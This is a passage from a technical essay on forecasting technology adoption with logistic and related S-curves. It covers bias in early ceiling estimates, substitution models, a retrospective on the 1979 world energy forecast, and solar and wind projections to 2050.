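Nonlinear least squares had the more accurate median estimate of the two uncorrected methods, but it is too unreliable to use because a quarter of its estimates were more than twenty times the true ceiling. For an adoption share, that would be far above 100%. Both methods gave biased ceiling estimates until adoption reached 30% to 40% of the ceiling, but estimates of the growth rate were close to correct throughout.

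Some of this bias seems to come from the fitting method rather than the lack of data. Early in adoption, noise on the Fisher-Pry scale is almost the same as noise proportional to adoption. Yet when Wagenvoort simulated proportional noise of 0.1 and fitted the logarithm of adoption, the early estimates were roughly unbiased. The bias became clear only with noise of 0.25, and even then it ended at 10% to 15% of the ceiling.

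The range for Fisher-Pry regression is also suspiciously narrow. With these settings, noise should bend the last few observations slightly upward in more than a quarter of the simulations, and the best fit would then be the highest ceiling the search allowed, a hundred times the true one. Yet no estimate exceeded twice the true ceiling. When many ceilings fit almost equally well, the result can depend on where the search starts and when it stops, which may have kept these estimates low. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos et al., 2020), a broad review of the field, similarly warns that a fitted S-curve flattens "as early and as low" as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse.

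### Correcting the estimate

Wagenvoort proposes a correction that uses simulations to measure the bias and then removes it. It has four steps:

1. Fit a logistic to the real data by Fisher-Pry regression, which gives first estimates of the ceiling, growth rate, midpoint and noise.
2. Simulate many histories with the same growth rate, noise and number of observations, but with a known ceiling. Stop them at different stages of adoption, fit each one in the same way, and calculate the average ratio of the estimated ceiling to the true one at each stage.
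3. Find the stage that matches the real data by comparing the number of years between the last observation and the estimated midpoint.
4. Divide the first estimate of the ceiling by the ratio for that stage, then use the new ceiling to estimate the growth rate and midpoint again.

If the first fit gives a ceiling of 32% of households, and the simulations at the matching stage give an average ratio of 0.4, the corrected ceiling is 32% divided by 0.4, or 80%. The simulated histories can use any ceiling, because multiplying both the ceiling and the data by the same number leaves the Fisher-Pry transform unchanged. For the same reason, the corrected ceiling can exceed 100%, which is impossible for a share. A first estimate of 50% would become 125%, and the forecaster would have to cap it.

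In the simulations, the correction brought the median estimate close to the true ceiling, but individual estimates still varied a lot. With a true ceiling of 80%, a quarter of the corrected estimates would be below 48% and another quarter above 100%.

The method also needs the right noise model. If the errors have a constant size in percentage points, the bias depends on the unknown ceiling, so the forecaster cannot simulate the bias. More noise also weakens the correction. With noise of 0.2 and data that stop at 1% to 5% of the ceiling, the median corrected estimate was only 30% to 80% of the true value.

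Real data are noisier still. Wagenvoort estimates noise of about 0.52 for global solar capacity, 0.42 for the electric share of new car sales and 0.36 for the electric share of cars on the road. Each electric-car series has only 15 observations. In simulations with noise of 0.5 and 20 observations, the bias reversed, and the median estimated ceiling was too high at every stage. The simulations also treat errors as independent from year to year, whereas the 120-technology study models errors that partly carry over to the next. A run of bad years can look like the approach to a ceiling, as it did for electric service in the early 1930s.

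In the corrected forecasts, solar capacity grows from 1,852 gigawatts in 2024 to about 9,000 in 2030, and electric cars rise from about 5% to more than 25% of cars on the road. Wagenvoort presents these forecasts as illustrations of the method and leaves testing it on technologies with known final levels to future work. Until someone runs that test, the correction is more useful as a warning about early estimates than as a way to estimate a ceiling.

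### Why a low ceiling matters more in the long run

An early fit that underestimates the ceiling also puts the midpoint too early, so the errors partly cancel at first. Suppose a technology has a true ceiling of 80% and k = 0.3, and has just reached 4% of households. The typical Fisher-Pry fit would give a ceiling of 32% and a midpoint three years too early. After five years, the forecast would be 12% and the true share 15%. After ten years, they would be 23% and 41%, and after twenty years, 31% and 76%. By then, nearly all of the error comes from the ceiling, and it does not shrink in later years.

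Wagenvoort suggests that this bias could explain Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The simulations support the long-run underestimate better than the short-run overestimate. A short-run overestimate would require an estimated growth rate that is too high, and the median estimate in the main simulations was within about 1% of the true value.

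Every simulated technology was certain to follow its curve to a known ceiling, so an estimate from the first 5% could fall well below it. Real products can stall early, so the bias is not evidence that any particular technology's ceiling is higher than forecast. Multiplying every early estimate by 2.5 would improve forecasts for products that keep rising but worsen them for those that stall early.

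Sandberg and colleagues point out that early estimates of the ceiling also tend to be about twice the current level. This happens whenever a logistic fit places the midpoint near the present, because the midpoint is half the ceiling. They suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound if growth slows in proportion to adoption or later, and as an upper bound if it slows sharply while adoption is still low. Forecasters can rarely tell from early data which case applies, so they have to rely on their knowledge of the technology.

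A forecast can turn out too low for reasons other than fitting bias. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 study that used a logistic model to predict a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times that number. Fitting the curve too early may have caused some of the error, but later waves also raised the total, and no fit to the first wave could have anticipated them.

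### Setting the ceiling from other evidence

A forecaster who cannot estimate the ceiling from early data needs another source for it. Physical and demographic limits are the easiest to defend. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, and a technology cannot reach more than 100% of households. But these limits are only upper bounds, and a forecast that treats one as the expected outcome will often be too high, as the 100% forecast for dishwashers was.

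Forecasters can also be right that a limit exists but expect it to take effect too soon. The amount of oil in the ground is finite, and in 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues collected many later predictions that a peak was imminent, made while production kept rising.

Expert judgement can account for factors that a physical limit leaves out, such as how many kitchens have room for a dishwasher. Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, turn such judgements into a prior for the Bass model and update it with sales data. They note that a mistaken prior matters less as data accumulate. A mistake about the ceiling will be among the last to be corrected, however, because the data needed to correct it arrive around the midpoint, which could be decades away for a slow technology.

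Experts may also base their estimates on the technology as it is now. A Georgia Tech text on logistics quotes the president of Ericsson, Kurt Hellstrom, who said in 2000 that analysts in 1980 had predicted one million mobile phones in use by 2000 and were "wrong by 599 million". The anecdote comes from the head of a company that sold phones, and it concerns the number in use on one date, not a ceiling. Still, someone judging the mobile phone by the equipment of 1980 could easily have set its ceiling very low.

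Past technologies provide better evidence about speed than about ceilings. Maier and Scherer note that estimates of p and q have been published for a broad range of products. Langrené and colleagues describe a model for several countries in which p and q depend on national characteristics, but each country still needs its own estimate of market potential. A ceiling taken from a past technology may be wrong for a new one, as the refrigerator's ceiling was for the dishwasher. It will also tend to be too high, because most of the records are of technologies that succeeded.

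Knowing the growth rate can improve an estimate of the ceiling. In 500 simulations, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling from five observations in the first part of a logistic curve. Their estimates averaged 0.88 of the true value when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it, but knowing it made the estimates vary more between trials. The test was favourable because their prior for the ceiling ranged from zero to twice the true value, which centred it on the right answer.

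When none of this evidence is convincing, a forecaster can show several ceilings instead of choosing one. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) forecasts the number of particle accelerators up to 2050 with four logistic curves, each assuming a different final market size. In a test on data from 2007 to 2014, the logistic had an average error of 12%, compared with 16% for an exponential trend and 25% for a straight line. This gives some support for using a logistic over a few years, but the test is too short to show which of the four ceilings is right. Readers can see how much the 2050 forecast depends on the assumed ceiling, but they still need a reason to think one curve more likely than another.

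## What happens to the forecast when a newer technology arrives?

None of the curves compared so far can fall. However, *Dynamics of energy technologies and global change* (Grübler, Nakicenovic and Victor, 1999) treats decline as the normal last stage of a technology's life, which begins when better competitors take its share.

Substitution models include the competing technology in their equations. Most of them work with market shares, which add up to 100%, so one technology can gain only what the others lose. An older technology then peaks and declines instead of levelling off at a permanent ceiling. However, the forecaster has to decide when the next competitor will arrive.

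### From two technologies to three

The Fisher-Pry transform comes from a model of a market with only two technologies. If f is the newer one's market share, then

df/dt = k × f × (1 − f)

ln(f / (1 − f)) = k(t − t0)

This is a logistic with a ceiling of 100%, and the older technology's share, 1 − f, is its mirror image. Suppose a new product has 5% of a market and k is 0.15. Its share reaches 19% after ten years, 51% after twenty and 83% after thirty, while the old product's share falls from 95% to 17%. A forecaster who had fitted a logistic to the old product's rise would still predict a share of nearly 100%.

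Fisher and Pry assumed that once a substitution has progressed by a few percent, it will go to completion. This fixes the ceiling at 100%, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate it. A later version by A. W. Blackman allows a lower ceiling, which the forecaster must then estimate. Michalakelis, Varoutas and Sphicopoulos (2010) point out in *Innovation diffusion with generation substitution effects* that these models are also limited because they track shares rather than volumes. A product can lose share for years while its sales grow.

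When a third technology arrives, the second one's share rises to a peak and then falls. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) presents J. S. Metcalfe's argument that the two-technology S-curve is a special case of a more general rule, replicator dynamics. Under this rule, a technology gains or loses share depending on whether it suits the market better or worse than the average competitor. In the simplest version, the ratio between any two shares grows at a constant rate.

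Suppose technology A has 90% of a market, B has 9.9% and C has 0.1%. B gains on A at 5% a year, and C gains on B at the same rate. B's share peaks at about 62% after seventy years and falls to 20% by year 120. A forecaster who left out C would predict 98% for B in that year.

### Successive generations of a product

In 1987 John Norton and Frank Bass extended the Bass model to products that arrive in generations, such as computer chips or mobile networks. Their model follows volumes as well as shares. For two generations, the equations are

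N1(t) = m1 × F1(t) × (1 − F2(t − τ))

N2(t) = (m2 + m1 × F1(t)) × F2(t − τ)

N1 and N2 are the levels the two generations have reached, and τ is the year the second goes on sale. F1 and F2 are Bass curves that rise from 0 to 1, and F2 is zero before the launch. The first generation has a market potential of m1. The second adds m2, from people who would never have bought the first. The last factor in the first equation removes users who have moved to the second generation, and the second equation adds them to the newcomers.

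Suppose m1 is 60% of households, m2 is 20%, and the second generation arrives in year 10. Both generations have p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the values used earlier for the Bass model.

| Year | First generation | Second generation | Either generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 10 | 49% | 0% | 49% |
| 15 | 39% | 26% | 65% |
| 20 | 11% | 65% | 76% |
| 25 | 2% | 78% | 79% |
| 30 | under 1% | 80% | 80% |

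The first generation peaks at about 50% between years 11 and 12 and never reaches its potential of 60%. If the second generation had arrived in year 5, the first would have peaked at only about 34%. The height of the peak therefore depends on when the second generation launches, which a forecaster in year 3 would probably not know.

The last column still levels off at a fixed ceiling, because the two equations add up to m1 × F1 + m2 × F2, which rises to m1 + m2. In the model, every generation peaks except the latest, which stays at its ceiling until someone adds a successor to the model.

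The standard version also gives every generation the same p and q. Michalakelis and colleagues cite Islam and Meade, who studied IBM mainframes and mobile phones in several European countries and rejected that assumption in most cases. Michalakelis and colleagues model two generations as one process whose ceiling moves when the second appears. They report accurate forecasts for second- and third-generation mobile networks, but their procedure estimates the new generation's effect only once that generation is on the market.

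### The 1979 forecast of world energy

A fifty-year forecast may have to account for several competing technologies, including some that don't exist yet. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) is a forecast of this kind that treats wood, coal, oil, natural gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for a single market. Marchetti and Nakicenovic fitted their model to world energy use from 1860 to 1974.

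Market shares can't all follow logistic curves at once and still add up to 100%, so the model assigns each source to one of three phases:

1. A growing source follows a rising logistic fitted to its own past shares.
2. A declining source follows a falling logistic, and newcomers do not affect it.
3. The oldest source that is still growing is the saturating one. It receives whatever share the others leave.

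If wood and coal together have 20% of the market, and gas and nuclear have 25%, oil gets the remaining 55%. As the newer sources grow, oil's share stops rising and then shrinks. On the Fisher-Pry transform, its line bends downward. The model ends the saturating phase when the line is closest to straight, measured by the ratio of its curvature to its slope, and extends the line straight from there. The next-oldest source then becomes the saturating one. Marchetti and Nakicenovic derived these rules from a few cases and then applied them to about 300.

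They found that a new energy source takes about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the world market, which corresponds to a k of about 0.046. They argued that a forecaster could ignore a source that had not yet appeared, because at that pace it would hardly matter for its first fifty years. They advised more caution for West Germany, where the same rise took only 20 to 30 years.

Nuclear power had only about 1% of the market in the early 1970s, too little to fit a curve. The forecast therefore used an assumed share of 6% in 2000, based on progress by then and official plans, with 10% as an alternative. It also included a hypothetical source, "solar or fusion", that enters around 2000 and grows as fast as nuclear.

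In a back-test using only data from 1900 to 1920, the model had closely matched the shares of the following fifty years, even though that period included a depression and a world war. Its largest error was about seven percentage points, for natural gas. But Marchetti and Nakicenovic had already seen the whole record when they wrote the rules. The back-test also left out nuclear power, which was too small before 1970 to affect the results much.

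They forecast a fairly rapid end to coal, a large role for natural gas, and a negligible one for solar, geothermal and fusion energy over the next fifty years. Marchetti (1984), in *On the Long-Term History of Energy Markets*, was more emphatic, ruling out a return of coal because no substitution he had analysed had shown a revival.

### How the forecast turned out

By 2000 coal had about two and a half times its projected share of world energy, and gas had about half of its own.

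| Source | Projected for 2000 | Actual, 2000 | Implied for 2025 | Actual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10% | 25% | about 3% | 30% |
| Oil | 25% | 37% | about 10% | 37% |
| Natural gas | 52% | 25% | about 60% | 27% |
| Nuclear | 6% | 7% | about 23% | 6% |

The projected and actual fossil fuel figures for 2000 come from *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008), which compares the outcome with the version Marchetti first published in 1977. The projections for 2000 add up to only 93%, perhaps because that version had more nuclear power. The actual nuclear share for 2000 is from the International Energy Agency.

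Marchetti and Nakicenovic published their projections as graphs, so the values for 2025 are rough calculations from their rules. Nuclear continues along the line from 1% in 1970 to 6% in 2000, and the imaginary source follows the same path thirty years later. Coal and oil decline with a k of 0.046, and gas makes up the rest. If oil declined at half that rate, its share would still fall to 16% by 2025.

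The actual shares for 2025 come from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) and count only the four sources in the table, because Marchetti and Nakicenovic left hydropower out of their world totals. They also converted nuclear electricity into the heat needed to produce it, at an efficiency of 33%. The Energy Institute now does almost the same, according to *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026). The actual figures for 2000 include hydropower in the total, so the fossil shares for that year would be a few points higher on the 1979 definition. None of these differences in method could account for errors this large.

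In his 1984 paper, Marchetti also expected the world to burn 80 billion tonnes of coal (counted in tonnes of a standard energy content) between 1975 and 2050, even if total energy use grew by 3% a year. At the 2025 rate of coal consumption, that amount would last about fourteen years.

The forecast for new sources has held up better. Solar power supplied only about 1.7% of the world's energy in 2025, forty-six years after the forecast. But it was growing by 30% a year and providing most of the growth in renewable energy, the largest source of new supply.

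### Was the logistic to blame?

In 2000, coal's share was 15 percentage points above its projection, oil's was 12 points above, and gas's was 27 points below. Shares add up to 100%, so an error in one source must be offset by errors in others. The projection had oil well into its decline by then, so gas was probably assigned the remainder. If so, much of the error for gas came from the forecasts that coal and oil would decline.

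Vaclav Smil, an energy researcher, argued in 2000 that many forces had reshaped the energy system after 1973 and that substitution between energy sources had given way to largely stable shares. Devezas and colleagues list the causes Smil suggested, including the resurgence of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the collapse of the Soviet Union and greater efficiency in China. The oil price shocks of the 1970s clearly had a large effect. According to the Energy Institute, world oil consumption grew by 7.8% a year before 1973 but by only 2.2% a year from then until 1979. It then fell and took ten years to recover. Governments responded with measures such as fuel efficiency standards, and power companies burned less oil.

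These shocks can't explain why the forecast for oil was too low, because they reduced oil use. Without them, oil's share in 2000 would probably have been further above 25%. They better explain the error for coal, which replaced some of the lost oil.

Nuclear power's stall also explains less of the forecast's error than it seems to. In 2000, when the forecasts for coal and gas were already badly wrong, nuclear was close to its projected 6%. By 2025 it was about 17 points below the share the model implied, but in the model nuclear's share mainly affects gas. If Marchetti and Nakicenovic had assumed that nuclear would stay at 6%, their rules would have put gas at about 77% in 2025 instead of 60%, making the gas forecast even worse.

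The timing also raises doubts about explanations that begin in 1973. In *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, Modis (2024) found that coal and gas first deviated from the pattern as early as the mid-1960s. If that is right, the pattern began to break before the oil shocks, and within the data that Marchetti and Nakicenovic used to fit their curves. H. B. Stewart pointed out the flattening of the curves in a 1989 book, more than ten years before Smil did.

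The forecast assumed that a declining energy source keeps declining until it disappears, which was a more serious problem than the choice of S-curve. A Gompertz curve would have changed the predicted speed of coal's decline, but any curve that falls steadily towards zero fails when coal's share stops falling.

Modis notes that Fisher and Pry had warned about "locked" market segments, where a substitution may not be completed. Oil in transport is a good candidate. Marchetti and Nakicenovic's charts show oil almost disappearing as a primary energy source by 2000 in West Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium. They asked what cars would run on, and suggested liquefied gas, hydrogen or methanol. In 2025 oil still supplied between 42% and 54% of the energy in Germany and the other three countries. Grübler and colleagues explain such delays by arguing that long-lived technologies that belong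 to a network, as cars do with refineries and filling stations, are hard to displace even when a competitor is better.

Coal's persistence has more to do with where energy is used. In Britain, coal has fallen below 1% of energy supply, much as the model would suggest. But the rich countries of the OECD used 70% of the world's energy in 1965 and only 37% in 2025, because demand grew faster elsewhere. Coal supplies about 11% of energy in the OECD and 37% outside it. If those shares were the same but the OECD still used 70% of the world's energy, coal would supply about 19% of the world total instead of 28%. Coal's share of world energy can therefore stop falling even while coal declines in many countries.

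China burned more than half of the world's coal in 2025, which few people in 1979 would have predicted. China's growth made the forecast much worse, but even excluding China, coal's share of the four sources in the table is 18%, about six times the 3% the forecast implied.

The error therefore seems to come mostly from treating energy as one market in which any source can completely replace any other. That assumption may be closer to the truth for a single use, such as generating electricity. A forecaster using a substitution model should at least check whether the new technology can do everything the declining one is used for.

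### Two attempts to repair the model

Devezas and colleagues thought that substitution was still under way and that Marchetti had overlooked a competitor, energy efficiency. They measured efficiency by the world's economic output per unit of energy. If that output rose by half, they divided a fuel's share by 1.5 and assigned the difference to efficiency, so a fuel with 45% of the market was counted as having 30% and efficiency got the other 15 points. They also counted oil and gas as a single source because the two have similar origins and often the same producers and pipelines. With these changes, the logistic pattern returned.

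The idea is reasonable, since better insulation does replace heating fuel. But efficiency here is the remainder from a calculation, and its size depends on the starting year. Their adjustment also improves the forecast for oil but worsens the one for gas. They estimate that the world's output per unit of energy rose by about 45% from 1970 to 2000. Dividing the actual shares in 2000 by 1.45 lowers oil to about 26%, very near the projected 25%, but lowers gas to 17%, compared with a projected 52%. They also fitted their curves partly to official projections up to 2020, which assumed nearly constant fuel shares and steadily rising efficiency. A constant share divided by rising efficiency has to fall, so some of the pattern came from these assumptions.

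Modis accepts that the old model is "unquestionably no longer valid", and he started again with data from 1965 to 2020. He grouped coal with oil, because both are heavy polluters, and combined wind, solar, biomass and geothermal energy as renewables. Most of the shares then followed nearly straight lines on the Fisher-Pry transform. Modis extended these lines to 2050 and assigned the remaining share to renewables.

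| Source | Modis's projection for 2025 | Actual in 2025, by the older method (approximate) | Modis's projection for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and oil | 54% | 57% | 30% |
| Natural gas | 26% | 23% | 31% |
| Renewables except hydropower | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| Hydropower | 7% | 6% | 7% |
| Nuclear | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The projections count energy by an older method, which Ritchie and Rosado call the substitution method. It multiplies electricity from wind, solar and hydropower by about 2.5 to show how much fossil fuel would have produced the same amount. The Energy Institute no longer uses this method, so the actual figures in the table are its 2025 data converted back to it.

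After five years, the projected shares are fairly close to the actual ones, but coal and oil have declined more slowly than forecast. Their combined share in 2025 was about what Modis had projected for 2022. Total energy use was around 4% higher than projected, probably just outside Modis's 90% range. Modis also projected that solar would overtake wind in about 2024, and in electricity generation it did so in 2025.

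Modis projects that solar alone will provide 26% of the world's energy in 2050. Under the new way of counting, the output of the same number of panels would count as only about 13%. Anyone who checks the forecast in 2050 will need to know which method Modis used.

The 2050 shares deserve less trust than the early results suggest. Modis looked for combinations of sources that produced straight lines, so their straightness is weak evidence that they will continue. Devezas and colleagues restored the pattern with a different grouping. Modis also drew the thirty-year lines for nuclear and for coal and oil from only nine years of data, 2012 to 2020. He gives error ranges for total energy use but says that the uncertainty of the shares cannot be reliably quantified. Yet he argues, with confidence similar to Marchetti's in the 1980s, that only events on the scale of a major war or working nuclear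 fusion would disturb most of the curves.

### A history-based forecast of nuclear power

A history-based model can also allow for sudden breaks through the width of its forecast range. Wagenvoort tested this with nuclear power, using the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, the priors from past technologies and the same widening of the range as in the other back-tests. This was a deliberately difficult case. Nuclear generation grew by about 30% a year during its expansion, and then growth dropped after each of the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

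With data up to 1974, Wagenvoort's model gave a median forecast for 2024 of about 11,000 terawatt-hours of useful energy a year, more than four times the actual figure of about 2,500. The nuclear share implied by the 1979 energy forecast is also about four times the actual share in 2025, so using data on past technologies did not make Wagenvoort's median forecast more accurate. But Wagenvoort's forecast also had a 95% prediction interval, and the outcome fell inside it, near the bottom.

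A planner in 1974 with this interval forecast would have known that a nuclear industry a quarter of the expected size was possible, even without knowing why. A single-line forecast would not have shown this. But a very wide interval will contain almost any outcome, so one success is little evidence that the width was right. The interval also doesn't help predict when a break will occur, because the model treats breaks as random variation and has no information about reactor safety, regulation or cost.

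Wagenvoort's second forecast used data up to 1984, when nuclear power's growth had already slowed after Three Mile Island, and it matched the next forty years reasonably well. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* attributes the end of nuclear power's rise to Chernobyl. But the forecast came fairly close using data that ended two years before that accident, so at least part of the slowdown was probably under way already.

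The model's errors for oil were much smaller than its error for nuclear power, partly because oil was a mature technology by the 1970s and had less room to depart from its curve. With data up to 1972, just before the first price shock, later oil use stayed within the 95% interval. With data up to 1979, when consumption peaked before falling, the median forecast was up to about 20% too high.

In both cases, the technology grew more slowly or dipped for a few years, but it did not disappear. The model's curves never turn down, so if nearly all users abandoned a technology, as they are abandoning the landline, its adoption would eventually fall below even a very wide forecast interval.

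## How far apart are the models after fifty years?

Suppose 1% of households own a new appliance in year 0 and 5% own one in year 10. Each model in the table passes exactly through both points. The columns show the share each model forecasts for 10, 25 and 50 years after the last observation.

| Model | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 100% ceiling | 21.5% | 76.5% | 99.5% |
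| Bertalanffy-Richards (β = 2/3), 100% ceiling | 19.5% | 64.4% | 97.3% |
| Gompertz, 100% ceiling | 14.2% | 36.0% | 70.5% |
| Logistic, 60% ceiling | 19.7% | 51.5% | 59.9% |
| Logistic, 20% ceiling | 13.6% | 19.4% | 20.0% |
| Exponential | 25% | over 100% | over 100% |

The first row is calculated with the Fisher-Pry transform. With a ceiling of 100%, the transform is ln(1/99) = −4.595 in year 0 and ln(5/95) = −2.944 in year 10. It rises by 1.651 in ten years, so the growth rate k is 0.1651 per year. Fifty years after the last observation, the transform is −2.944 + 50 × 0.1651 = 5.31, which converts back to 1/(1 + exp(−5.31)), or 99.5% adoption. With a 60% ceiling, the transform is ln(1/59) in year 0 and ln(5/55) in year 10, and k is almost the same, at 0.168.

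The exponential model multiplies the share by five every decade, so the forecast passes 100% after about 19 years. For the first ten years, it is at most a few percentage points above the logistic model's forecast.

After ten years, the Bertalanffy-Richards curve with a 100% ceiling and the logistic with a 60% ceiling give almost the same share, 19.5% and 19.7%, so a forecaster probably couldn't tell from a decade of data which curve was right. After fifty years, the two shares differ by 37 percentage points.

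Switching from the logistic to the Bertalanffy-Richards curve changes the fifty-year forecast by only two percentage points if the ceiling stays at 100%, whereas lowering the logistic's ceiling to 60% changes it by forty. By then, a fast logistic has reached whatever ceiling the forecaster chose. The Gompertz curve is an exception, because after fifty years it is still rising by about a point a year and needs another 28 years to reach 90%. Its long-range forecasts were systematically too low in Wagenvoort's back-tests, which is a reason to give less weight to its fifty-year forecast of 70.5%.

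Errors in the early data also matter less at fifty years than at twenty-five. If the share in year 10 was really 4%, the logistic with a 100% ceiling gives 59% instead of 76.5% after twenty-five years, and 98% instead of 99.5% after fifty.

### Adding a successor

If a better appliance reaches 1% of households 25 years after the last observation and then spreads along the same logistic curve, with a k of 0.165, it is in 38.5% of households after another 25 years. If owners and non-owners of the old appliance adopt the new one at the same rate, and adopters discard the old one, the old appliance keeps 61.5% of the 99.5% share it would otherwise have had, or about 61% of households.

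That result depends heavily on when the successor arrives. The old appliance ends at 23% if the successor reaches 1% ten years earlier, and at 89% if it reaches 1% ten years later. A ten-year error in predicting the arrival of an appliance that doesn't exist yet can therefore matter about as much as confusing a 60% ceiling with a 100% one.

A forecaster might give the successor a 50% chance of arriving on the original date and otherwise expect no successor within fifty years. The average forecast is then about 80%, but neither outcome is close to that. Reporting both outcomes with their probabilities would be more useful.

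### When speed still matters

The speed of adoption affects the share at fifty years if adoption is still under way then. The next table compares two logistic curves that start from a share of 5%. One takes 20 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, and the other takes 60.

| Ceiling | 20-year rise, after 25 years | 20-year rise, after 50 years | 60-year rise, after 25 years | 60-year rise, after 50 years |
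|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93% | 100% | 25% | 67% |
| 60% | 57% | 60% | 22% | 47% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 14% | 19% |

For the fast technology, the fifty-year share equals the ceiling in every row. For the slow technology with a 100% ceiling, mistaking the 60-year rise for a 20-year one would make the forecast 33 points too high, while mistaking the ceiling for 60% would put it off by 20 points. At 25 years, speed affects the share more than the ceiling does, unless the ceiling is very low.

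A logistic takes 1.34 times as long to go from 5% to 95% of its ceiling as it takes to go from 10% to 90%. A technology now at 5% of its ceiling will therefore reach 95% within fifty years if its rise from 10% to 90% takes less than about 37 years. Greene and colleagues found a typical national rise of 27.5 years, well below that limit, but the time varies a lot between types of technology. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their median growth rates.

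| Type of technology | Median k | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Fraction of the ceiling 50 years after reaching 5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital technologies | 0.26 | 17 | practically 100% |
| Energy supply | 0.26 | 17 | practically 100% |
| Appliances | 0.13 | 34 | 97% |
| Transport | 0.12 | 37 | 96% |
| Infrastructure | 0.08 | 55 | 74% |

For most infrastructure, a fifty-year forecast needs a good estimate of speed as well as of the ceiling. A quarter of the infrastructure series have a speed, k, of about 0.05 or less. At 0.05, a technology would reach only 39% of its ceiling in fifty years.

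Greene and colleagues found that technologies spread faster when they were newer, smaller, cheaper, simpler, more standardised and shorter-lived, and when they needed less material for their price. A technology commercialised a decade later than another had a k about 0.02 higher. Characteristics of the technology explained more of the variation in speed than characteristics of the country did. State capacity, or how well a government can carry out its policies, explained only 2% of the variation on its own.

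Technologies sold to both individuals and firms spread slowest, although the researchers had expected them to spread fastest because they have two markets. The researchers had also expected technologies that replaced an existing one to spread faster, but these spread more slowly. Their median k was 0.13, which means a rise of about 34 years, compared with 0.22, or about 20 years, for technologies that replaced nothing. With a k of 0.13, the successor in the earlier example would reach only 21% of households by the end, leaving the old appliance with 79% instead of 61%.

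No combination of characteristics explained more than 32% of the variation in speed. Even at 32%, the typical error in predicting k is only about 18% smaller than if the forecaster had used the average k for every technology. The study also leaves out how far each technology eventually spread, so its results can help with the slow technologies in the table but not with choosing between a ceiling of 20% and one of 100%.

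### Solar and wind in 2050

In their August 2026 paper, Wagenvoort and colleagues used the records of past technologies to forecast solar and wind power in 2050. They forecast amounts of energy rather than adoption shares, and they looked only about 25 years ahead. But solar has been growing so fast that its forecast already depends mainly on the ceiling.

The median forecast for solar is about 85 petawatt-hours (PWh, or trillion kilowatt-hours) of useful energy a year, roughly as much as the world consumes today. The 90% prediction interval is 18 to 290 PWh for solar and 4 to 17 PWh for wind. Useful energy is what remains after losses for purposes such as heat, light and motion.

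The version in Wagenvoort's thesis has a slightly lower solar median, about 80 PWh, and a wider interval, from 13 to 470. The wind interval is unchanged, with a median of about 5 PWh. The solar median is therefore about 16 times the wind median, although solar supplied 1.9 PWh in 2024 and wind just over 2.

The reason is that the model places solar and wind at different points on their curves. It estimates that in 2024 solar was at about 2.2% of its eventual ceiling (90% interval 0.3% to 14%) and wind at about 43% (12% to 63%). Wind's growth seems to have begun to slow, while solar's is still almost indistinguishable from noisy exponential growth.

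Dividing solar's 1.9 PWh by 2.2% gives a ceiling of about 86 PWh, close to the median forecast of 80 PWh for 2050. Dividing by the ends of the range around 2.2% gives ceilings of 14 and about 630 PWh, near the ends of the forecast interval. For wind, the same division gives about 5 PWh, which is also the median forecast. The 2050 forecasts are therefore close to the estimated ceilings, as with the fast logistic in the appliance example.

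Solar's exponential growth cannot last until 2050. Its useful output has grown by an average of 37% a year. At that rate, it would pass the world's present consumption of useful energy in about 2036 and reach roughly a hundred times that consumption by 2050. The data up to 2024 contain little information about when growth will slow.

Wagenvoort also calculated when solar capacity would reach the milestones in the International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario, using three assumed ceilings. Capacity was 2.2 terawatts (TW) in 2024.

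| Assumed ceiling | Reaches 5.5 TW | Reaches 12.5 TW | Reaches 24.2 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 TW | 2033 | never | never |
| 26 TW | 2030 | 2035 | 2049 |
| 40 TW | 2029 | 2034 | 2039 |

Making the ceiling four times as high brings the first milestone forward by only four years, but it means the last milestone is reached in 2039 instead of never. The dates would be uncertain even if the ceiling were known. Wagenvoort tested the method on past technologies, using each technology's true ceiling but only the data from below 2.5% of that ceiling. The method typically predicted that they would reach 90% of the ceiling 12 years later than they did.

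### Where the ceiling comes from

A prior lets a forecaster use past technologies to choose between ceilings that fit the new data equally well. Suppose the forecaster in the appliance example considers logistic curves with ceilings of 20%, 60% and 100%, and gives each a prior probability of one third. All three fit the two observations exactly, so those observations cannot change the probabilities.

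Five years later, a new survey finds the appliance in 10.7% of households. The three curves predicted 9.1%, 10.4% and 10.7%. The forecaster multiplies each starting probability by how likely the new observation would be under that curve, then rescales the results so they add up to one. If surveys are typically off by about 10% of the true value, the probabilities become 12%, 43% and 45%. The low ceiling now looks unlikely, but the survey gives little evidence for choosing between 60% and 100%. If similar technologies in the past had usually ended near 60%, the forecaster would have started with a higher probability for that ceiling, and it would still be higher now.

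Wagenvoort's model uses a continuous range of ceilings, growth rates and midpoints. The ceilings of steel mills and mobile phones are in different units, so the prior expresses a technology's ceiling as a multiple of its present level. The median ceiling is about 60 times the present level, or about 114 PWh for solar. Before the model is updated with solar data, the prior assigns a probability of only about 1% to a ceiling below seven times the present level.

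This prior has a large influence because solar's record shows no sign of approaching a ceiling. Wagenvoort writes that the estimated ceiling is "not identified from observed saturation in the data" and comes instead from the prior. The data rule out very low ceilings, since growth would already have slowed if one were close, but they are much less informative about high ones.

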